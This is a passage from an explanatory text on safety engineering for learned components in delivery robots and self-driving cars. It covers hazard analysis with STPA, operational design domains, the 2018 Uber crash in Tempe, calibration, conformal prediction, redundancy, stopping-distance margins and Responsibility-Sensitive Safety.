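- It must not start crossing a street unless it can finish without a phone signal.
- It must not stop on a dropped kerb. If it gets stuck there, it must alert the operator within 10 seconds.

A tester can check each of these, whereas nobody could check a requirement that the robot "behave safely near people".

### What STPA adds to a list of component failures

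Older methods mostly look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each part failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. For the robot, engineers using either method would quickly list a jammed wheel, a flat battery and a dead camera. They might even list "stop when the signal is lost" as the remedy for a broken radio, although that rule causes the danger when the robot is in the middle of a street.

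The Mars Polar Lander is a well-known example of a loss in which no part broke. Leveson and Thomas recount that the sensors on its legs gave a false landing signal when the legs unfolded. The software then shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains this as an error in the controller's "process model", the information about the world on which it bases its commands. Shutting down the engines would have been correct if the craft had been on the ground.

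A robot's process model comes largely from its learned components, so engineers need to ask what each command would do if that model were wrong, and also what would happen if the component were right. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives the example of a network that accurately measures the distance to old lane markings that no longer apply. The car then steers into the wrong lane, and testing the network's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

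According to Leveson and Thomas, in the comparisons they know of, STPA found every cause that the older methods found, along with many others, and took less time and money. They helped develop and promote the method, so this claim needs independent support. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023), which covers two industrial robots, notes that practical guidance is still hard to find. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck looking for causes, and proposes a fixed structure that also helps reviewers find gaps.

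The older methods remain useful too. For example, an engineer can treat a wrong prediction as a kind of failure and trace its effects, as *Safety* recommends. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combined STPA with a separate method for software and worked out the robot's tasks with clinicians. People who know the setting can name dangers that a robotics engineer would miss. But *Safety* warns that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

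### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for functional insufficiencies, sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether the machine handles them safely. A robot passing an adult on a dry pavement is probably known and safe. A low sun that blinds the camera is known and unsafe, so the developers can add a sensor or keep the robot indoors at sunset. Some situations are unknown but safe. The hardest are unknown and unsafe, because nobody can design a remedy until someone identifies the situation.

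Testing is meant to reduce the number of unsafe situations that developers don't know about. Testers run the robot through varied streets and simulations to find these situations. Engineers then redesign the robot or keep it out of them, and repeat the test to check that the danger is gone. Developers can also learn from what the public posts online. The study *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* collected 117 TikTok videos of encounters with delivery robots, along with 2,067 comments, and found that people needed help with unexpected robot behaviour and with working out who should go first. Such videos can't show how common an encounter is, because people tend to post the unusual ones.

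Known and unknown dangers also need different safeguards. Smith and colleagues expect prevention during development to work for much of the hazardous behaviour that engineers anticipate. For unanticipated behaviour, they rely more on detecting the problem and recovering from it during operation.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how much is still missing from their log of surprises. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. If N is the number of surprises in the log and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear only once, then

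probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

If 40 of 1,000 logged surprises are of kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. This is because if we took one surprise from the log at random and treated it as the latest to arrive, it would be new only if no other entry were of the same kind, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 entries. If another 20 kinds appeared exactly twice, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way.

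If the fleet logged 20 surprises a day, it would meet a new kind about 0.8 times a day, or between five and six times a week, though this rate should fall as the log grows. Fixing every kind already in the log would not lower this rate, but all of the remaining surprises would then be new. The rate per day or per mile is therefore more informative than the percentage of surprises that are new. Neither figure measures how dangerous the new kinds will be. One could kill someone even if most are harmless, such as an inflatable snowman.

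The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- **The surprises are independent.** If one street festival produces 30 similar entries in an afternoon, its kinds look common and the estimate comes out too low.
- **Staff sort them consistently.** If someone merges 20 of the 40 rare kinds into common ones, the estimate drops to 2% although the robot is no safer.
- **The log is complete.** A robot that passes too close to a blind pedestrian without anyone noticing adds nothing to it.
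- **The future resembles the past.** The streets, the seasons and the software must stay much the same.

Moving the machine to a new city breaks the last assumption. Suppose that 10% of the surprises there involve things the old city did not have, such as trams, and the other 90% follow the old pattern. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is then 10% plus 4% of the remaining 90%, or 13.6%. The developers could not have calculated this from the old log, because it had no record of trams. They need a new period of supervised operation to estimate it.

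### Writing the operational design domain and keeping the machine inside it

An operational design domain keeps some of those surprises away from the machine. It might allow the delivery robot to operate only in daylight, on dry or damp ground, on mapped pavements at least 1.5 metres wide and in streets with a 30 km/h speed limit. The hazard analysis and the domain depend on each other. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes an analysis that starts from the types of road the car may use. If the analysis then finds a hazard that the engineers can't manage, they have to narrow the domain.

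Each condition also needs a way to enforce it. Uber relied on software to enforce some conditions on its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, and on people to enforce others. After one of the cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the whole programme. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the domain: mapped urban and rural roads, no highways, a top speed of 45 mph, and no heavy rain or snow. Uber allowed testing in the dark.

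Software let the operator switch on the automated system only on a mapped road, and the car constantly compared its surroundings with the map. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, it warned the operator, then began to slow down if nobody took over. However, the operator had to judge whether the rain was too heavy. Relying on human judgment can work when an attentive person is on board, but an unattended robot needs another way to check the rain.

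A machine can measure its position and count its neighbours fairly easily, but measuring whether a scene resembles the training data is much harder. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026) analyses warehouse robots with a limit of 40 per zone, which a computer can enforce by counting. But the basic design in the analysis cannot detect unusual lighting or gradual changes in the data.

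*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the probabilities a neural network produces do not fully reflect its uncertainty, so they cannot guarantee that it will flag its errors. Suppose the robot's domain excludes slush, and the only check is a camera network trained on clean pavements. The network may label slush as wet tarmac with 99% confidence, and the robot will then continue outside its domain. Floods, school buses and roadworks can cause the same problem for a robotaxi.

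Developers can reduce this risk by writing conditions that a separate source, such as a thermometer or a weather service, can check. In the example, they could keep the robot in whenever it has snowed recently and the temperature is near freezing. This would cancel some deliveries on clear pavements, but the decision would not depend on the camera network recognising something it had never encountered. Even then, a condition such as "daylight" may be broader than the training data if the cameras recorded only in summer.

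### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, at a point with no crossing. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. NTSB investigators reconstructed what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response of the software |
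|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, with no path into the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted movement along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Switched between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted movement along the next lane |
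| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Identified an imminent collision and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The car detected her with enough time to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software predicted movement partly by assigning objects likely goals. It assumed, for instance, that a vehicle would continue along its lane. It assigned no such goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, and could predict that someone would cross there only by tracking them continuously as a pedestrian. The software also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each new label erased the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

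Uber had also programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, without warning the operator, to keep false alarms from causing violent stops. A situation counted as an emergency if the car would have to brake at more than 7 m/s² or increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

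A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little. If the car had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking would have built up too slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph. The car lost more time, 4.4 seconds, between detecting her and recognising the danger. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

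The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. In a separate track test, the system also avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably.

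The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency named her distraction as the probable cause.

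It also held that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine improves. Yet about five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. The company had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and gave the job of safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

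### What a hazard analysis could have caught

Uber's operators routinely met people crossing roads away from crossings, and practised for this with motorised dummies. A hazard analysis that included the operators would have told the software designers about these pedestrians, and the designers could then have asked what the car would do. In STPA's terms, the missing prediction leads to no brake command, and the one-second suppression leads to a late one. Both were deliberate features of the design, so a reviewer could have found them without road testing.

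The discarded tracking record is a less obvious hazard, but engineers who expected the network to misclassify objects should have asked what would happen after it did. They could also have foreseen that an operator might stop paying attention, since decades of research on automation had described the problem. A list of component failures would probably have missed most of these hazards. The automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

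No analysis could have predicted the exact sequence of labels the network would give this woman, or how often such a sequence would occur. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the company's records since September 2016 showed no collision with a pedestrian. But the designers could still have required the car to slow for any object moving towards its path, whatever its label, and accepted more false alarms or a lower speed.

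The decisive hazards are easier to identify after a crash than beforehand, when they are part of a list of hundreds. For an analysis to help, someone at Uber would also have needed the authority to stop the tests until engineers had dealt with the results.

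## Safety margins inside the learned component

Once a hazard analysis has identified the mistakes that could hurt someone, developers can try to make the learned component less likely to make them. Several statistical methods serve a purpose similar to thickening a rope. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) looks for machine-learning counterparts to four safety strategies that engineers use in many fields.

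| Strategy | Ordinary example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can inspect, or one that uses only causes of the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A thicker rope | Training against the worst case |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Declining to answer |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and warning signs | Open data and code, and software that guides its operators |

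Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether. The National Academies describe a network that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. An engineer could find and delete that rule in a model simple enough to read, but the networks that detect pedestrians are far too complex. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that explaining a network's answers afterwards does not make it inherently safe either, because the explanation is not the rule the network uses. Procedural safeguards help people find mistakes but add no margin to the network itself, so the remaining options are safety reserves and safe failure.

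### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples. If only 2% of the pictures show fog, a network can do badly in fog and still have an excellent average. Varshney's reserve replaces the average with the worst case in a set of possible conditions:

minimise over h the largest value over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

Here h is the model and θ is whatever the developers don't know, such as the weather in which the car will drive. R(h, θ) is the model's risk under those conditions, and R\*(θ) is the risk of the best possible model if θ were known. The ratio of R(h, θ) to R\*(θ) corresponds to a safety factor. Developers can also minimise the largest difference, R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin.

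Two hypothetical pedestrian detectors show how this changes the choice.

| Conditions | Share of scenes | Lowest possible miss rate | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Night | 8% | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Average | | | 2.34% | 2.44% |
| Largest ratio to the lowest possible rate | | | 4 | 2 |
| Largest difference from it | | | 30 points | 2 points |

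Detector A does better on average, but Detector B does better on both measures of the worst case. Fog hides people from any camera, so without comparing each detector with the best possible one, training would concentrate on fog even where no model could do better.

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a related limit, which is also relevant to the cyclists discussed earlier. Developers can require that the risk to a protected group be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Under this limit, a car that failed to detect 1% of other pedestrians could fail to detect at most 1.25% of wheelchair users.

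Developers, not the formula, choose which conditions belong in the set, and a detector trained against night and fog has no reserve against snow. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, suggest writing the choice down as a table. In their example, 40% of driving is on fine days, 30% on fine nights, 20% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights. Each combination has its own required accuracy, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians by day but 85% at night, when recognising vehicles matters more. If the set is defined mathematically, for example as all distributions within some distance of the training data, someone has to choose the distance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) mentions using prior knowledge or extra validation data to choose it, or trying several values.

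A developer who leaves fog out of the set gets a better worst-case figure, so someone else should review the set. The National Academies recommend having several teams draw up the requirements independently and checking whether the teams agree. The National Academies also warn that a single model built to withstand every change in a very large set may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They expect better results from mixing several models or switching between them.

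### Restricting the domain or generalising

The simplest way to shrink the set is to keep the machine out of difficult conditions. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that George Pappas, chair of the National Academies committee, said safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a certain level of safety, while machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments.

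Thomas Dietterich, another member, attributed the difference to what each group measures. Machine-learning researchers have mostly measured average accuracy, so they consider a model better if it works in more environments. Safety engineers worry about the worst case, and every new environment could contain a worse one.

The engineers' habit seems the better starting point for a machine about to enter public use, because nobody can test a model in all environments. But the model must still generalise within a narrow domain. The National Academies note that a machine in an open world will encounter unfamiliar objects even inside its domain. For example, a robotaxi that drives only on dry days in one city may still come across a new type of electric scooter.

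### Why high confidence is not a margin

A neural network usually gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, but a confidence of 0.99 isn't necessarily a comfortable margin. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

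Engineers often measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers. For 800 of them, its average confidence is 0.99 but only 96% are right. For the other 200, its average confidence is 0.70 and 65% are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.034. The network is overconfident in both groups, and in the first it makes four times as many mistakes as its confidence implies.

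According to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), influential work in 2017 held that modern networks were poorly calibrated. By 2021, researchers had found that more accurate networks were generally better calibrated, although calibration still suffered when conditions changed. Developers can correct much of a network's overconfidence by fitting a simple curve that maps its raw confidence to observed success rates. This takes little data, according to the National Academies, but the data must closely match what the machine will encounter after release.

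A network can be well calibrated on average and still dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose the answers a detector gives with 99% confidence are right 99.5% of the time in clear weather and 89.5% of the time in fog. If 5% of the scenes are foggy, their average accuracy is exactly 99%. During a week of fog, however, more than one in ten of these answers would be wrong.

A classifier's confidence can be even less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. A classifier in effect draws boundaries between its categories, and its confidence tends to rise with distance from the nearest boundary. Varshney explains that this makes sense where there are many training examples, because the boundary runs through the region where the categories overlap. Where there are few or none, the boundary's position depends on the assumptions built into the model. An unfamiliar object can therefore lie far from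 any boundary and receive high confidence based on almost no evidence.

A robot's confidence can refer to its next movement or to the whole task. Zollo and Zemel studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 simulated trials each, and used the probability of the chosen movements to estimate whether the whole task would succeed. In the six combinations that they first followed through time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a robot may still have high confidence in its next movement after it has knocked over a bottle.

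Zollo and Zemel reduced the expected calibration error by up to about 40% by averaging the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. But their models were fine-tuned and ran only in simulation, so the improvement may not carry over to an unfamiliar kitchen.

### A certified radius around each picture

Certified robustness offers something closer to a measured margin. It is a proof that a network's answer will not change if the input changes by less than a stated amount. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network classify each one and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label stays the same for every change smaller than a radius, which in its simplest form is

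radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹ reverses the Φ used for the hoist, turning a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all of the picture's colour values.

If the colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. Adding noise raises σ but also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers p, so the radius may not grow. More copies help only slightly. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the radius would be about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence, and a moving car has no time to classify that many copies of every frame.

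A radius of 1.16 is also small when spread across a whole picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they all change equally, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.3% of the range in each, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Fog that changed every value by 10% of the range would move the picture by 38.8, or 33 times the radius.

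An unfamiliar object can change the picture by much more than the radius. If an overturned pushchair covers 1,000 pixels of empty road and shifts their colour values by 30% of the range, it changes the picture by 16.4, about 14 times the radius. The new picture has its own radius, but the proof shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network labels the pushchair as a shadow, the certificate can confirm that slightly different pictures of it would get the same wrong label.

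Certified robustness is therefore mainly a defence against tiny, deliberate changes like the one that made a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Even against such changes, the National Academies report that networks have not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, an established test. They note that changes in weather often can't be described as simple changes to an image. One approach they consider promising is to train a generative model to imitate changes in weather and then verify the network against the model's output, but the proof would depend on how realistic the imitation was.

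### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and replaces its single answer with a set of possible answers. The set is larger when the network is less certain, and it contains the true answer at a chosen rate. For a set that misses the true answer 1% of the time, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Developers set aside 999 labelled scenes that the network did not train on.
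2. They give each scene a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus its confidence in the true label.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the threshold.
4. For each new scene, the program keeps every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of scenes and α is the permitted miss rate. Here it is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th score is 0.97, the program keeps every label with a confidence of at least 3%. A shape at dusk might get the set "pedestrian, cyclist, signpost", and the car would have to drive in a way that is safe in all three cases.

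If the new scene comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true label only if the score is in the top 10 places, and the chance of that is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any network and any scoring method, though a bad network will produce large, unhelpful sets.

However, the 1% is an average over all scenes. If 2% of the people a car meets use wheelchairs, the set could omit the right label for one in four wheelchair users and about one in 200 other people, and the overall rate would still be 1%. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but then they need enough examples of each.

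The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 scenes, the true miss rate can be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%, depending on which scenes were drawn. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* therefore distinguishes the average guarantee from a stricter one that must hold for most calibration sets. In this example, using the 995th score instead of the 990th would make developers about 97% sure that the true rate was below 1%.

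Either way, the rate is far too high for public safety. A robotaxi that passed 500 pedestrians a day and judged each person once would leave the right label out of the set about five times a day. It would correct many of these mistakes using later video frames, but perhaps not in time. Lowering the rate takes more data, because a miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 labelled scenes. That is 999,999 scenes for one miss in a million and nearly a billion for one in a billion. With fewer scenes, the score required by the formula lies beyond the end of the list, and the program can keep its guarantee only by including every label.

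### What happens when conditions change

The ranking argument needs exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the old and new scenes would not change their joint probability. A foggy week after a sunny calibration period breaks this condition, and a robot's own actions can break it too. *Rewind-IL* (2026) describes how small errors move a robot into situations unlike those in its training data, where further errors accumulate until it can't recover.

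Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a version of conformal prediction to set the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x, a standard object detector, so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Recalibrating on night scenes brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

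Fog caused a smaller problem. On a set of about 1,000 photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used one threshold for all weather. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

This is a small preprint study, but it shows that a guarantee can hold while the detector is useless in practice. No car could brake for 43 false alarms in every image, and the 20% limit was already very lax. The car would also need a way to select the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

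A safety margin can remain large enough when conditions change. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested prediction sets meant to contain a vehicle's true path 90% of the time. Sets calibrated on 31,185 examples of slow traffic contained the true path in 99.8% of 8,644 examples of fast traffic, because fast vehicles follow straighter paths. The paper's conclusion that a change in speed never reduces coverage goes too far, because the test only moved from slow traffic, which is harder to predict, to fast traffic. Sets calibrated on fast traffic might well be too small for slow, turning vehicles.

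Researchers have also developed versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some change in the data. The guarantee in *When Environments Shift* (2026) holds as long as the new data stay within a chosen distance of the old. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* also allows a fraction of the new cases to be completely different, but its strict guarantee requires this fraction to be smaller than the permitted miss rate. If the permitted miss rate is 1%, the guarantee no longer holds when 1% of the scenes can be completely different.

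The sets grow as the permitted change widens. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested different mixtures of 26 domains and found that the ordinary method missed its target in some mixtures. A worst-case version met the target in every mixture but far exceeded it. The paper's own methods, which adapted to each mixture, also met the target, with less variation.

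### The cost of stopping too often

When a network's confidence is low, it can withhold its output, which Varshney calls the reject option. A person then examines the case. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this suitable only for decisions that can wait. If the machine must react within milliseconds, it can only stop in some reasonable way, as a train does when its driver lets go of the dead man's switch.

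Even a good rule for declining will cause mostly needless stops, because correct decisions are far more common than mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and 10 of them are wrong. A rule that catches 90% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions would catch 9 mistakes and cause about 200 needless stops, which is about 96% of all stops. If a remote operator needed two minutes for each stop, one robot would take up about seven hours of the operator's day. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was for the delivery robot in the middle of a side street.

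The right balance depends on how bad a missed object is compared with a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues propose a dial, λ, for the number of false alarms that developers would accept to avoid one miss. If the probability that a detection is real is p, ignoring it costs λp on average and acting on it costs 1 − p. The car should therefore act whenever

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If one missed pedestrian were as bad as 999 false alarms, the car would act on any detection with at least a 0.1% chance of being real. The network's probabilities would then have to be calibrated well enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, which is very hard.

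*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings of this kind on robots that pick up and place objects. A small network estimated the risk of task failure from the internal signals of the robot's main network, and conformal prediction set the alarm threshold. The tests included clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. The standard version was trained only on ordinary trials, while SAFECAST added trials with altered scenes and instructions. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught and have a maximum of 1.

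| Robot's main network | Alarm in every trial | Standard version | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The altered trials helped in all four cases. But on the real arm with π0, an alarm that went off every time would have scored 0.73, higher than either version. That score implies that the arm failed in about 58% of trials. Such an alarm would be useless because the robot would never finish anything. The comparison therefore also shows a weakness of F1 scores when failures are common.

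There was also little data for this arm. The ordinary calibration trials included only 14 successes, and SAFECAST had 9 more. Because the threshold is set from successful trials, it limits false alarms but not missed failures. With 14 successes, the formula cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 15. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding altered trials does not restore the formal guarantee, and that the alarm may still fail under unfamiliar changes.

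Detecting unfamiliar objects directly can fail because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If it learned to tell cars from lorries by their length, it might not detect that a new vehicle has no wheels. Developers can test a novelty detector on objects they left out of the training data, but the unfamiliar objects the machine meets in use may be quite different.

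### Two networks that fail together

Another way to gain a reserve is to run two networks and rely on one to catch what the other misses. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli's objection to duplicate programs applies here too, because the networks may share a cause of failure. If p is each network's failure rate and s is the share of failures with a common cause, then

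probability that both fail ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

With s at 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The second adds less than one in a million.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two networks both fail | Three networks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

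Once 10% of the failures have a common cause, a third network adds almost no protection, because that cause makes it fail too. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause would be more useful.

Two networks could fail from a common cause. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that a blocked view, a long distance or a poor image tends to make an object harder both to identify and to locate. The paper is describing two outputs of one detector, but two networks that share a camera would also share a blocked view. They may have the same gaps in their training data too. The answers to Zollo and Zemel's 20 rewordings are even less independent, since they all come from a single network. Different training data and different types of sensor should reduce the overlap, though heavy snow can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

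Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each network gives a false alarm in 1% of scenes and the car brakes whenever either does, it could brake needlessly in up to 2% of scenes. Braking only when both networks detect a pedestrian would reduce the false alarms, but the car would then miss any pedestrian that either network missed.

Developers can estimate the overlap without waiting for millions of cases by collecting the first network's failures and checking how often the second network fails on the same scenes. If the first network fails once per 1,000 cases, collecting 300 failures takes around 300,000 labelled scenes, which a large developer could manage. If the second network fails on 30 of those 300, the overlap is about 10%. If it fails on none, the overlap is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, and the joint failure rate is below about one in 100,000. But the estimate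 applies only to the conditions tested. If they didn't include fog, the overlap in fog could be much larger.

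## Safety margins around the learned component

However well developers train a network, it will sometimes miss a pedestrian, so they also need safety margins outside the software. Spare distance, spare time and limited force are physical quantities, so engineers can compare them with what the machine needs, much as they compare a rope's strength with its load.

### Spare stopping distance

A car at speed v that takes t seconds to begin braking and then slows at a steady rate a stops within

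distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² stops in 6.7 + 15.0, or about 22 m. With a delay of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², it stops in 13.4 + 22.4, or about 36 m. Suppose a car stops in 22 m on a dry test track, but its designers let it drive at this speed only where it has 36 m of clear road ahead. The safety factor is then about 1.65 and the safety margin is 14 m.

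The car covers those 14 m in just over a second. If a pedestrian is standing 36 m ahead and the brakes work as they did on the track, the outcome depends on how late the network detects her.

| Delay in detecting her | Distance left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| 0.5 seconds | 29 m | Stops with 7 m to spare |
| 1.0 second | 22 m | Stops with less than 1 m to spare |
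| 1.5 seconds | 16 m | Hits her at 19 mph |
| 2.0 seconds | 9 m | Hits her at 28 mph |
| Never detects her | | Hits her at 30 mph |

Uber's software lost 4.4 seconds in Tempe, about four times this margin. The margin also has to cover everything else that can go wrong. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it allows for half a second of late detection, or none if the brakes also take a full second to respond.

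Slowing down is the simplest way to restore the margin. If a parked van limits the view to 20 m, the maximum speed under the cautious figures is 9.3 m/s (21 mph).

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring detectors by the harm their misses could cause, since a miss matters more when there is less room to recover. The metric checks whether an undetected object was close enough to matter and estimates the speed of a collision with it. It then multiplies the detector's score by a factor that ranges from 0.9 for an almost harmless bump to 0 for a crash that would probably kill someone.

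### Following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, the car ahead needs some distance to stop too, so a following car can leave a gap shorter than its own stopping distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how short the gap can be. They worked at Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The smallest safe gap is

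gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond, might be accelerating at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s. If the rear car's response time ρ is 0.5 seconds, its maximum acceleration a during that time is 2 m/s², its minimum braking b is 6 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking B is 8 m/s², the required gap is 7.0 + 17.3 − 11.2, or about 13 m. Raising B to 10 m/s² increases the gap to 15 m. If B were infinite, meaning the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 24 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that such caution would prevent normal traffic, and wanted regulators to set the values.

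When the gap becomes too short, the following car must, after its response time, brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Each dangerous episode therefore begins at a safe gap and ends at a safe gap or a standstill, with no collision in between. Applying this argument to every episode proves that the car never hits the one ahead, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, to confirm the proof for movement along the lane.

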